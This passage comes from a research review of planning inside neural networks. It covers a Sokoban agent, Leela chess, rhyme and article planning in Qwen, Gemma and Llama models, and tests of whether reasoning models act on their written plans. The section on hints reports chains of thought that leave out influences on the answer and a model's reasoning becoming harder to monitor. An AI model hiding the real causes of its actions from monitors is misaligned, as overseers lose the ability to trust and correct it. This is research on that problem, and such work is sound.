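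The network clearly passes the graded tests of decoding, use and redirection described earlier. It also does reasonably well on selectivity, since agents with altered plans could still walk, push boxes and finish the level. Its generality is more limited. The network forms plans in levels with five or six boxes, although it was trained on levels with four, but the evidence from other games is a preliminary study of a simplified Pac-Man. "Planner" is therefore a fair name for a functional part of this network, as long as it refers only to planning routes on a Sokoban board.

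It would be a stretch to call the planner a separate module. The plan is present in all three layers, although only eight channels pick out the next action and pass it on. Editing those channels changes the action about 99% of the time. But planning is nearly all the network does, so there is little else for a planner to be separate from.

An engineer who built such a planner would probably give it a world model that predicts the result of each push, a store for the plan, and an evaluator that compares routes. The trained network does these jobs too, but it divides them differently:

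| Job | Where the network does it | What happens when researchers interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the plan | Values in the path channels | Erasing them makes the agent fail many more levels |
| Predicting the result of a push | Kernels that extend routes, with negative values at obstacles | Making a wall's value positive sends the plan through the wall |
| Evaluating routes | The size and sign of the values that store the plan | Giving one route a head start makes the network prefer it |
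| Choosing a route | Inhibition between path channels | Removing the connections leaves two rival routes active |

The store and the evaluator are not separate, since one number records both that a push is in the plan and how strongly it is favored. Prediction and choice depend on weights, and researchers can disturb either one while the plan remains readable. But the kernels that predict where a push leads also search and prune. A diagram with one box per job would therefore name the jobs correctly but wrongly show each one as a separate part.

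The evaluator also favors routes that can be completed sooner, a preference the reward doesn't specify. The reward deducts points for every step, so shorter routes are better. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with a route of 13 squares and one of 7. When each was two squares short of completion, the network took the longer route. When the long route had three squares to go and the short one had two, it took the shorter. The network usually picks short routes because they are finished sooner. This is a good substitute for counting steps, but it can fail when researchers supply partly completed routes.

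Reward produced this planner without examples or a search program, but it did so in a network that was already well suited to holding a plan. The network's layers have the same layout as the board, and its kernels treat every square alike, which suits a game where a push works the same way everywhere. Guez and colleagues also trained recurrent networks without this grid. One of them solved only 74% of levels, and they found no gain from extra thinking time in networks of that kind. Size also matters, since a DRC with one layer and one tick per move represents only a short-term plan, according to *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), by several of the researchers who later found the path channels.

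### Look-ahead in a chess network

The best evidence from a transformer comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that combines a network with a tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, removed the search and studied the network that proposes moves. This network treats each of the 64 squares as a token and picks a move in a single pass through 15 layers, yet plays at a rating above 2600 on Lichess.

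Jenner and colleagues used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. In each, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. The researchers asked whether the network represents this third move before making the first.

Activation patching suggests that the chess network looks ahead. Researchers replaced its activations on one square with those from a slightly altered position. When they did this in layer 10 for the square where the third move would land, the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Patching the most sensitive unrelated square lowered them by 0.55 on average. One attention head often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square, and cutting that connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.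 A probe also predicted the third move correctly 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares it with others. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. The extent of this look-ahead depends heavily on the position on the board.

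Leela is weaker evidence that reward alone can produce a planner, however, because its training used search. A tree search explores possible continuations of a game and visits promising moves more often. The network learned to predict these visits from the position alone, using games that an earlier version had played with search. Its training data included the moves the search favoured but not the steps the search took to find them, so the network still had to learn its own way to look ahead. Unlike the Sokoban network, though, it was trained to copy a planner's conclusions.

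Even when a network looks ahead, the look-ahead also may not determine its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network would play if it stopped at each layer. In 8,648 hard puzzles, a middle layer had the right move and the final output didn't. The tests that Jenner and colleagues had used showed that look-ahead was working in these puzzles, but the late layers overrode it in favour of safer moves, often when the solution required sacrificing a piece. Steering the network away from this preference recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. An agent can thus have a working planner and still act against its plan, so transcripts of failures are poor evidence that no planner exists.

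### How far this carries over to language models

These results show that training can create planning machinery that no engineer specified, but not that it has done so in a language model. Jenner and colleagues explicitly decline to draw that conclusion from Leela.

One difference is how the networks can store a plan. The Sokoban network has a place for every square and updates these places from one move to the next, whereas a language model has no such map of its task. Leela, a transformer, can look ahead without recurrent ticks, but it too has one position for each square of the board.

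The training also differs. The DRC that Taufeeque and colleagues studied started from random weights and trained for two billion steps on a single game, where poor planning quickly lowered its score. A language model learns from text before it is trained by reward, and that later training covers many kinds of task. It can also write a plan down and read it back, so training by reward may be less likely to produce a latent one.

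Finally, Sokoban is unusually easy to study. Bush and colleagues could describe any plan with a handful of labels per square, and could tell at once whether a decoded route made sense. The agent researching railway bridges might next check a date, try another archive or question whether the town hall had an architect at all. Researchers have no complete list of such steps to train probes on. If they found no plan in the agent's activations, they could have been looking for the wrong one.

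## Do language models plan before they write?

Researchers have tested this mostly with rhyming couplets, in which the second line must make sense and rhyme with the first. A writer who thinks only about the next word may reach the end of the line and find that no rhyming word fits, while one who picks the rhyme first can lead up to it. Couplets test latent planning because the model writes out no plan before the second line, so any rhyme it picks early must be in its activations.

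### The rabbit experiment

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, writes couplets. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its most likely reply was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To look inside the model, the researchers used a transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's feed-forward blocks but has many more units. Only a few of these units, called features, are active at a time. Each tends to respond to one idea, so a person can label it by reading the texts that activate it most.

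Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had helped activate them. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at that point, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". This line differs from the original well before the last word, because the original contains "like", which sets up a comparison with a rabbit. The "rabbit" features had also contributed to that word. The researchers also injected a feature for "green", taken from another poem, and Haiku ended the line with "green" even though it doesn't rhyme. The same intervention had no effect at the other positions they tried.

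They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and in 70% of cases the line ended with the injected word. Some of these lines lead up to the word nicely. After a first line about moonlight, for example, Haiku wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". But in a poem about a bot named Claude, it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", which doesn't prepare for the word at all. The 70% therefore measures how often the injected features determined the ending, not how often the rest of the line adapted to it.

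The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may have written the others without planning, or the transcoder may have missed the relevant features. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) add that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one model, and that outsiders can't repeat the experiment because Haiku's weights are private. Later studies have used open models.

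### "An accountant"

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) turns the rabbit example into a definition with two conditions. Suppose a model has read n tokens and has a representation of a word t.

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1. It has to affect a later token, not just the next one.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write words before t that make t fit.

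Take the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. A probe might well find "accountant" in the activations at "is", but researchers have to remove it to see what the model uses it for:

| Invented result of removing "accountant" | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The model still writes "an accountant" | The information was there, but the model didn't need it |
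| The model writes "an", then a different noun | Forward planning only |
| The model writes "a", then a different noun | Forward and backward planning |

Many sentences can't distinguish the last two possibilities. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the word "is" would come next whatever the capital was, so planning backward from "Austin" wouldn't change it. Even more simply, if a model always continues 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, although counting in twos requires no plan.

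Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, on 458 descriptions of this kind. "A" was correct for 353 of them, so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time without planning ahead. The informative cases are the 105 that need "an". In another task, the models had to complete sentences about animals leaving, using "there is" if one dog remained and "there are" if several did.

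| Qwen3 model | Writes "an" when needed | Writes "is" when one animal is left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Never | Fails |
| 4B | Sometimes | Slightly less than half the time |
| 8B | More often, but under 80% | Always |
| 14B | Over 80% | Always |

The small models could do the subtraction, but they didn't use the answer to choose the verb that comes before it. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the verb, even the wrong one, the models gave the correct number, which produces sentences like "there are 1 dog".

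To see whether the larger models did, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to find the features at "is" that represented the upcoming noun. Setting these features to zero made a model less likely to write "an" in cases it had got right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases it had got wrong, even in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a", presumably because "a" is the default. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help.

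Planning features influence the choice between "a" and "an" mostly through other features, including some that specifically promote "a" or "an". When Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while holding all the other features fixed, leaving only their direct influence on the output, the effects became much weaker. This counts against the objection that the vector for "accountant" might simply overlap with the vector for "an", which would raise the probability of "an" without anything we would call planning.

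Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but that is a less natural explanation for "is 1 dog", where the model showed the same pattern.

This is good evidence for a functional part in Qwen3-14B, though a narrow one. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, no model wrote "la" in more than 60% of the cases that required it, and few planning features were active. The plan also reaches only one word ahead.

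### Little long-range planning in couplets

Hanna and Ameisen used Qwen3-32B to write the first lines of 985 couplets, then had the smaller models continue them. The 14B model produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% counting matching vowels as rhymes.

The transcoders showed how the larger models rhyme. The model begins the second line with little sign of a plan. Features that detect the approaching end of a line of poetry later become active and direct attention heads back to the end of the first line. The heads copy the rhyme sound from there, which raises the probability of a rhyming word. Amplifying these features early in the line made the models rhyme more than two tokens too soon, and sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

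When writing a rhyming couplet, some language models represent the sound they need from the first line onwards, but mostly use it only when choosing the rhyming word. To test for planning directly, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and added those from a different couplet. The 8B and 14B models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is forward planning under their definition, because changing an early representation changed a later word.

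Backward planning also requires the words before the rhyme to prepare for it. Suppose the first line ends in "stayed" and the researchers push the model towards words like "night". If the model plans backwards, it should write a line that leads naturally to "night" or "light". With its last word removed, that line should be easier to finish with the new rhyme than the model's original line. Hanna and Ameisen gave the model both lines, still pushing it towards the new rhyme, and it reached that rhyme about equally often from each. The words before the rhyme had changed, but they hadn't made the new rhyme any more likely.

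Some results hinted at more local planning. In a few couplets, a feature for a word such as "night" was active in the 14B model shortly before it wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen injected features of this kind while the models continued children's stories. In a small share of outputs, the larger models wrote whole phrases that fitted the word. This effect depended on how strongly Hanna and Ameisen steered the models.

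### Information that the model doesn't use

Some earlier researchers took a successful probe as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen repeated one such experiment, in which a model reads a story's opening sentence and then writes a sentence introducing a new animal. They trained probes to predict the animal from activations at the last token of the prompt. The probes did reasonably well on Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, with F1 scores of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 (F1 combines misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect).

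They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a story that had led to a different animal. In every model they patched, the second story's animal appeared less than 10% of the time, and usually the animal didn't change at all. The models might have spread a plan over several tokens, and patching one token would miss such a plan. But the sentences showed little sign of a plan. One introduced "a small, curious fox", and those adjectives would suit most animals.

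Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found the same gap with couplets in a wider range of models. They trained probes to predict the rhyming word, which came on average about eight tokens after the line break. In the larger Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, a probe at the line break predicted this word clearly better than one at the first word of the new line. The difference grew with model size, from 0.11 in Gemma-3 1B to 0.38 in Gemma-3 27B. On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess from word frequencies, so the models seem to gather this information specifically for the rhyme.

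Ma and Rui next patched activations between pairs of first lines with different rhymes, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". If the activations at some position determine the rhyme, inserting the "fear" activations there should make the model finish the "fright" couplet with a word like "appear". The table gives the share of completions that switched rhyme when they patched every layer at one position.

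| Model | Patched at the last word of line one | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B uses the rhyme information at the line break. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, patching the line break had its largest effect, 63%, in layer 33 of 62. Patching the last word before the break worked in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, just as patching the line break started to work. Something in those layers copies the rhyme from the word to the line break, and the model uses that copy when it generates later words. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama models, patching the last word remained effective, while patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer.

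The probes probably do well in those models because attention copies information about the previous word's sound to the line break, whether or not any later computation uses it.

### Five attention heads

To find which components copy the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui patched individual attention heads at the line break and found that no single head had a measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by how strongly each read from the last word of the first line, and patched the top few together. Patching one, two or three heads still had almost no effect, but with five, the new rhyme appeared in 46% of completions.

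This test replaces everything the five heads produce, including anything they read from other words. To isolate the route from the last word, Ma and Rui used a method with two steps:

1. They ran the "fright" prompt with only the last word's activations replaced, and recorded what each head then wrote at the line break.
2. They ran the unmodified "fright" prompt and inserted the recorded outputs of the chosen heads.

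With the same five heads, this produced the new rhyme in 57% of completions, compared with 63% from replacing everything at the line break in the best layer. Random sets of heads had no effect.

Testing the heads one by one would have led to the conclusion that none of them mattered. Together, the five heads, spread over two layers, are a good candidate for a functional part that carries the rhyme forward. However, Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, and the rate at the best layer ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs, so the exact percentages are uncertain. They also measured only the rhyme, so their result establishes forward planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense but doesn't show whether the words before the rhyme prepare for it.

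### Do all language models plan?

Maar and colleagues reach a conclusion that seems to contradict much of this. They describe latent planning as universal, and present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. They tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families by steering, with the vector

s = 1.5 × (average activation before rhyme B − average activation before rhyme A)

which they computed from 85 first lines per rhyme and added at a single token. If A is "-ing" and B is "-ight", adding s should turn a couplet that would have ended in "sing" into one that ends in "light".

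Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, though less well in a few that rhymed poorly to begin with. Steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui also tried steering and got the same pattern as with patching. Maar and colleagues agree with them on where the rhyme is located but disagree on what to call the finding.

Maar and colleagues count steering at the last word of the first line as evidence of forward planning. This seems too generous, because the second line has to rhyme with that word. Changing "wing" to something like "light" would also redirect a model that used the rhyme only when it reached the final word of the second line. The case for planning in the smaller models therefore rests mainly on the evidence for backward planning.

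The researchers use regeneration to test whether a line leads toward its rhyme before the last word. They take a second line the model has written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", and delete its last word and the first line of the couplet. The model then has to finish the line with no sign that it was part of a rhyme. If it still tends to choose a word from the original rhyme family, the rest of the line must lead to that rhyme. In all 23 models, this happened more often than chance. Lines written while the model was steered toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme almost as often as normal lines led to the original one.

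Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same thing in Qwen3 and found hardly any of it, but they asked a different question. Their models still had access to the first line and were still influenced by the new rhyme, so a model could use that information at the end to complete either version of the line. Any small advantage from the words in between would be hard to detect. The regeneration test removes the other sources of the rhyme, so it detects weaker preparation.

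The test may also pick up things other than planning. A first line about the night could lead to a second line about stars, and "bright" would then fit whether or not the model had planned the rhyme. Steering controls for some of this by keeping the first line the same, but an average over lines ending in "night", "light" and "bright" may include their shared meaning. A model could also prepare only a few words ahead. If it settles on "light" two words before the end and writes "golden", the line passes the test even though the model didn't plan all of it.

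Gemma2 9B seems to work partly this way. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that read the rhyme from the end of the first line, and patching just those two reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering in four couplets. The heads read from the same place throughout the second line, but they significantly affected the next word only at certain points, usually towards the end.

The planned content can also be less specific than a word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer models towards "night" rather than the rhyming word "light", they changed the probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. These models may fix a sound early and select the word later, whereas "rabbit" itself was active in Haiku at the line break.

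The two studies' findings on articles are closer than they first appear. When Maar and colleagues steered models towards answers such as "whale" instead of "elephant", the use of "a" and "an" shifted in the right direction in all 23 models, whereas Hanna and Ameisen's smallest models always wrote "a". But slightly changing how often a model writes "an" is much easier than getting it to use "an" correctly, and every prompt in Maar and colleagues' study included an example with each article. Their vectors were also differences between questions that call for "an" and questions that call for "a", so they might contain some information about the article directly. Hanna and Ameisen address this problem with a test that holds the other features fixed, but Maar and colleagues have no equivalent test for articles.

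They did run a useful control on one small task, in which Gemma3 27B had to say how many keys were left. When the correct answer was three, steering made it write "is" in 9.4% of responses and "1" in 9.0%. To check whether the change in verb alone had caused the change in number, they wrote "is" into the prompt without steering, and the model never answered "1". In the few cases where steering worked, it had apparently changed the planned number as well as the verb.

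### A stricter test on poems and code

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2-2B the line about the carrot, and it answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They looked for features that promoted "habit" before the model reached the last word. They counted such a feature as planning only if suppressing it changed the next token, changed at least one token between that token and "habit", and removed "habit" from the line.

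No feature passed the test. The features for "habit" affected only the final word, where cues about sound and compulsion ("had to grab") came together. Gemma-2-2B therefore improvised a good rhyme on the same prompt for which Haiku had planned one.

The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which in Python requires an extra argument containing the index 1. While the model was choosing the comma that introduces this argument, a feature was already promoting the "1" that would come eight tokens later. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. In other cases the model improvised, sometimes within the same program.

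They also compared this model with the version from before it was trained to follow instructions. The earlier version did equally well on tasks where the trained model improvised, but worse on tasks that involved planning. It still showed signs of planning, so they conclude that the extra training improved an existing ability.

Their test can miss plans. If a model chose a rhyme early but the choice didn't affect the next token, their method would label this improvisation. They also excluded every case in which the planned word already appeared in the prompt, because the model might be copying it.

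### Reasons for the different results

Scale explains part of the disagreement. Within one family, larger models are usually better at rhyming and at choosing articles, and Gemma-3 starts to use the line break only at 27B. But Gemma2 9B also uses the line break, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B doesn't. Something in the models' design or training must matter too, but no one has identified it.

The task matters because planning isn't always needed. A model can write most couplets by looking back at the first line's ending as it nears the end of the second, since English usually offers a rhyme that fits. But it must choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the word that determines the choice. Maar and colleagues found that the heads that carry rhymes in Gemma2 9B contribute little to answering questions, where a different head is important. Hanna and Ameisen expect models to learn planning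 piecemeal, wherever it reduces their errors most. So if these models do contain planners, there may be several small ones with little in common.

Finally, transcoders can miss features, and patching one position can miss a plan that the model also keeps elsewhere. Maar and colleagues found an example of the second problem in Gemma3 27B. When they blocked later words from using information at the line break, the model still rhymed well by using the last word of the first line, and vice versa. Its rhyming broke down only when they blocked both. Blocking the line break alone would have suggested that it was unimportant, although Ma and Rui could redirect most rhymes by intervening there.

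### From one rhyme to a whole task

Choosing a rhyme eight tokens ahead is much simpler than planning a long task. The couplet supplies the goal, which is a single word or sound that the model needs to retain for one line. In the Sokoban network, researchers could see a plan change when a wall blocked it. Haiku had two candidate rhymes active at once, but the experiments don't show that it worked out where each would lead before choosing one.

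For the agent researching the railway bridges, a comparable latent plan would have to include something like "find the older bridge, then its designer, then the architect of the town hall". It would need to shape the first search query, persist through thousands of tokens of search results, and change when a third bridge turned up. These five studies cover general-purpose models writing a line of verse, a short answer or a small program. None of them tests an agent, so we can't infer from them whether a model trained to carry out long tasks has a plan of this kind.

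Hanna and Ameisen do suggest a reason why such training might help. When a model learns from existing text, it always sees the correct preceding words. If it fails to look ahead and so doesn't predict "an", the text supplies "an" anyway, and the model can still predict "accountant". In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own words. An agent that spends its first ten searches on the wrong bridge may run out of steps and get no reward, so the model is under more pressure to look ahead.

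None of these studies tested that idea. A test would compare one model before and after training as an agent, with the same interventions on both. Qwen3 would be a practical choice because Hanna and Ameisen's transcoders already cover five sizes, but researchers would first have to check that transcoders made for the original model still work on the retrained one.

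## Is a reasoning model's written plan its planner?

A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers or acts. Given the question about the railway bridges, it might write that it will first find out when each bridge was built and then look up who designed the older one. Unlike a rhyme that a model has picked in its activations, this plan is there for anyone to read. But the text could relate to the agent's actions in three ways:

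- It could do the planning. The model settles the order of the steps by writing it down, and later steps depend on what it wrote.
- It could report a plan that the network had already formed in its activations.
- It could merely accompany the actions, as a plausible commentary with no reliable link to their causes.

Researchers can interfere with the text to find out which is right.

| What researchers do | If the text does the planning | If it reports a plan | If it merely accompanies |
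|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the plan | The actions get worse or change | Little changes | Little changes |
| Resample it (let the model write that part again) | Later steps follow whichever plan comes out | The same plan comes out in other words | The wording varies and the actions don't |
| Edit it | The actions follow the edit | The actions follow the original plan | The actions stay the same |

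These experiments can't easily separate a report from a commentary unless researchers also find the decision in the activations and check whether the text matches it. Mixed cases are possible too, since a network could lean towards one plan before writing, and the text it writes could then keep it from switching to another.

### Resampling one sentence at a time

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured how much each sentence in a chain of thought affects the final answer. Their model was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason by distillation, which means imitating the written reasoning of a stronger model, here DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten hard maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect attempt at each. The 20 chains had 144 sentences on average. For each sentence S, they did the following:

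1. They kept the text up to and including S and had the model finish the problem 100 times.
2. They went back to the point just before S and had it finish 100 more times, writing some new sentence T in place of S.
3. They kept only the second set of attempts in which T differed in meaning from S.
4. They compared the final answers:

importance(S) = KL(p(answer | T instead of S) ‖ p(answer | S))

Suppose the model reaches the right answer in 70% of attempts after S and in 40% after other sentences, and the remaining attempts all give the same wrong answer. The importance of S is then 0.4 × log(0.4/0.7) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.3), or about 0.19. A sentence that doesn't change these percentages has an importance of 0.

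Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt, including those that went back on an earlier step, scored higher than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. Calculations seemed to matter most under an older method, in which the researchers stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer at once. That method credits the sentence that produces a number, even if an earlier plan had made the calculation inevitable.

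In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three bits. The model first calculated that five digits of four bits each make 20, and its chance of ending up with the right answer fell steadily. In the thirteenth sentence, it decided to convert the number to decimal, and the chance jumped. Forcing the model to answer at that point would have missed the jump, because it hadn't done the conversion yet.

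This is fairly good evidence that the text does some of the planning. Both sets of attempts have the same text, and so the same activations, up to the start of S. They diverge only because the next words are sampled at random. If the network had already fixed its plan, a different sentence should have made little difference. However, the network still determines which plans are likely to be written and carries out whichever one is, so the text can't be the whole planner. The researchers also picked problems where the outcome was uncertain, which favours this result, because on an easy problem any sensible plan might lead to the same answer.

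Bogdan and colleagues also found attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. Removing these heads lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, so they may be how an early plan influences later steps. But the attention a sentence received from these heads correlated only weakly (about 0.22) with its effect on later sentences, and that attention also depended on the sentence's position in the chain.

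### Hints that the model doesn't mention

Even a plan that steers the model may misrepresent why the model chose it. Researchers test for this by adding hints to questions. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), for example, the model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a note that a Stanford professor favours a different answer. If the model switches to the professor's answer, the researchers infer that the hint influenced it and check the chain of thought for signs of that influence.

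How often models mention such hints varies widely. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A chain of thought that omits the hint is an incomplete report, but the model may still rely on it heavily. The hint could change what the model writes at each step, and those steps could produce the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) uses resampling to find where a hint acts, since it might act early, late, or as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences. If a note in the prompt made the bridge agent favour a certain designer, its plan might never mention the note and still direct every search towards him.

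Agents can be hard to monitor whether or not their written plan is their planner. *Lie to Me* describes work showing that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor when it leaves out key factors. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought had become harder to monitor.

### Decisions that come before the reasoning

Some choices are largely predictable before the model writes any reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained linear probes on activations from just before the first word of the chain of thought to predict whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call a tool. On two sets of tool-use tasks, the AUROC was above 0.9 for both models, and above 0.95 in three of the four model-task combinations. These early predictions matched those made at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

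This fits the view that the text describes a decision already made, although the probes may partly be detecting the wording of the request. Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore also steered the models towards or away from calling a tool. The table shows how many of 100 decisions changed at the highest steering strength.

| Model | Tasks | Steered away from calling | Steered towards calling |
|---|---|---|---|
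| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector for an unrelated choice between true and false changed no decisions. When steering flipped a decision, the chain of thought often argued for the new action. In one case, a user asked for a song, but the only available tool adjusted the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B wrote that it couldn't play music. With steering, it noted the same problem but went on to justify setting the volume to 100.

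The reasoning in this example is a poor explanation of the call, because the researchers caused the call with the vector. But they applied the vector throughout the response, not only before the reasoning began, so it could have changed the reasoning text, which then led to the call. Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it reasoned first. With reasoning switched off, the four rates in its rows would be 18%, 29%, 20% and 27%. If the text only commented on a decision already made, it's hard to see why writing it would make the decision easier to change.

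### Swapping an agent's reasoning

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tests whether an agent acts on its reasoning. The agent works in a small file system built for the test, where it must archive every unlocked log file and leave locked ones alone. A background program sometimes switches a file's lock and announces the switch without giving the new setting, so the correct action depends on events the agent has to track. The history in the prompt always contains enough information to work out which files are locked.

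The experiments used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, whose reasoning can be switched off without changing the weights. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a log file violated a lock, compared with 1.4% to 2.3% when it reasoned before each command. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rates were 15.2% without reasoning and 3.4% to 4.8% with it.

Extra computing time could explain this improvement, whatever the text contained. The researchers therefore took 400 saved situations per model and changed only the text before the command.

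| Text before the command | Violations, Qwen3-8B | Violations, Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 40% |
| A row of dots as long as the reasoning | 47% | 40% |
| Reasoning from another episode | 82% | 40% |
| A correct table of locks and locations | 32% | 16% |
| The model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

These percentages come from only 25 to 128 attempts each, but the gap between the last row and the others is large. The content of the reasoning evidently matters. The correct table contained every fact the model needed, yet it helped much less than the model's own reasoning. The reasoning must therefore also work out what to do about the facts, which is a large part of what we expect a planner to do.

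Mouseli and Moayedi then made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. They had each model reason about both versions, then swapped the reasoning between them. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 45 of 114 pairs when it was unlocked and never when it was locked. Given the reasoning from the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file after the same swap in 41 of 104 pairs. Changing the history while keeping the reasoning fixed altered the decision to move the file in at most two pairs.

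Editing only the statements about the lock in the reasoning changed the action in just one pair. The model seems to act on its conclusion about what to do, even when facts stated earlier in the same text contradict it.

The written plan passes the editing test for both models, except with Qwen3.5-9B in pairs where the file's lock had switched since the start. In those pairs, swapping the reasoning raised the number of locked files that Qwen3.5-9B moved only from 7 to 12 of 303, compared with an increase from 4 to 39 of 122 for Qwen3-8B. It's unclear why, although Qwen3.5-9B rarely moved these files with its own reasoning either.

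The experiment covers only the next command, and the swapped text often leads right up to it. A plan for ten searches would have to guide the agent for much longer. Deleting earlier reasoning made little difference in this task, as long as the agent could reason again. Over eight turns, keeping all the earlier reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate by only 0.5 points, which could be chance. Over sixteen turns, it lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. The agent therefore seems to replan at each step more than it consults an old plan, although this might change if observations were also removed from the prompt.

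### Plans supplied from outside

Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, tested longer-lasting plans, but wrote them for the agent. They used customer-service and office tasks in which the agent could usefully look up two records in either order. One version of the plan put record A first and the other put record B first. For GPT-5.6 Luna on the shopping tasks, the results were:

| Plan in the prompt | Agent looks up A first |
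|---|---|
| A first | 90.9% |
| No plan | 84.9% |
| B first | 0.3% |

Replacing the agent's A-first plan with a B-first plan changes its choice by about 91 points, while deleting the plan changes it by only 6. Deletion understates the plan's influence here because the agent would probably have looked up A anyway. Across two models and three groups of tasks, switching priorities had an effect of 60 to 99 points.

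In a follow-up with 20 shopping tasks, the researchers traced this default to the order of a list. Luna normally looked up the first record in the customer's account. After they reversed the list, its rate of choosing A without a plan fell from 96.7% to 0%, and the measured effect of deleting the A-first plan rose from 3.3 points to 100 points. The plan was the same, and Luna followed it with either list order. So a written plan may still be able to control the agent even when deleting it changes nothing, and editing the plan to specify an unusual action is a better test.

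Following these plans didn't reliably help. Over 1,080 complete tasks, success rates with a plan ranged from 19.4 points below to 8.3 points above those without one. *From Plan to Action* (2026) found something similar in programming agents, which did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. Agents without a plan still explored the code and wrote a fix, so they evidently had a routine of their own that a bad instruction could disrupt.

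An agent might follow a plan it wrote itself less closely than one it was given, because a supplied plan arrives as an instruction and developers train models to follow instructions. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) scores how many of its own planned steps an agent completes on a scale from 0 to 3. This score doesn't show whether the plan guided the agent, because the task may require those steps anyway. *Project Ariadne* (2026) tests this more directly by replacing one step of an agent's reasoning with a contradictory one and rerunning the agent from there. However, it compares only the final answers, and an agent can reach the same answer by a different route. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) edits a model's own checklist so that a different decision becomes correct. None of these experiments edits a multi-step plan that an agent wrote for itself and then tracks the agent's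 tool calls to the end of the task.

### Does reinforcement learning teach new skills or when to use old ones?

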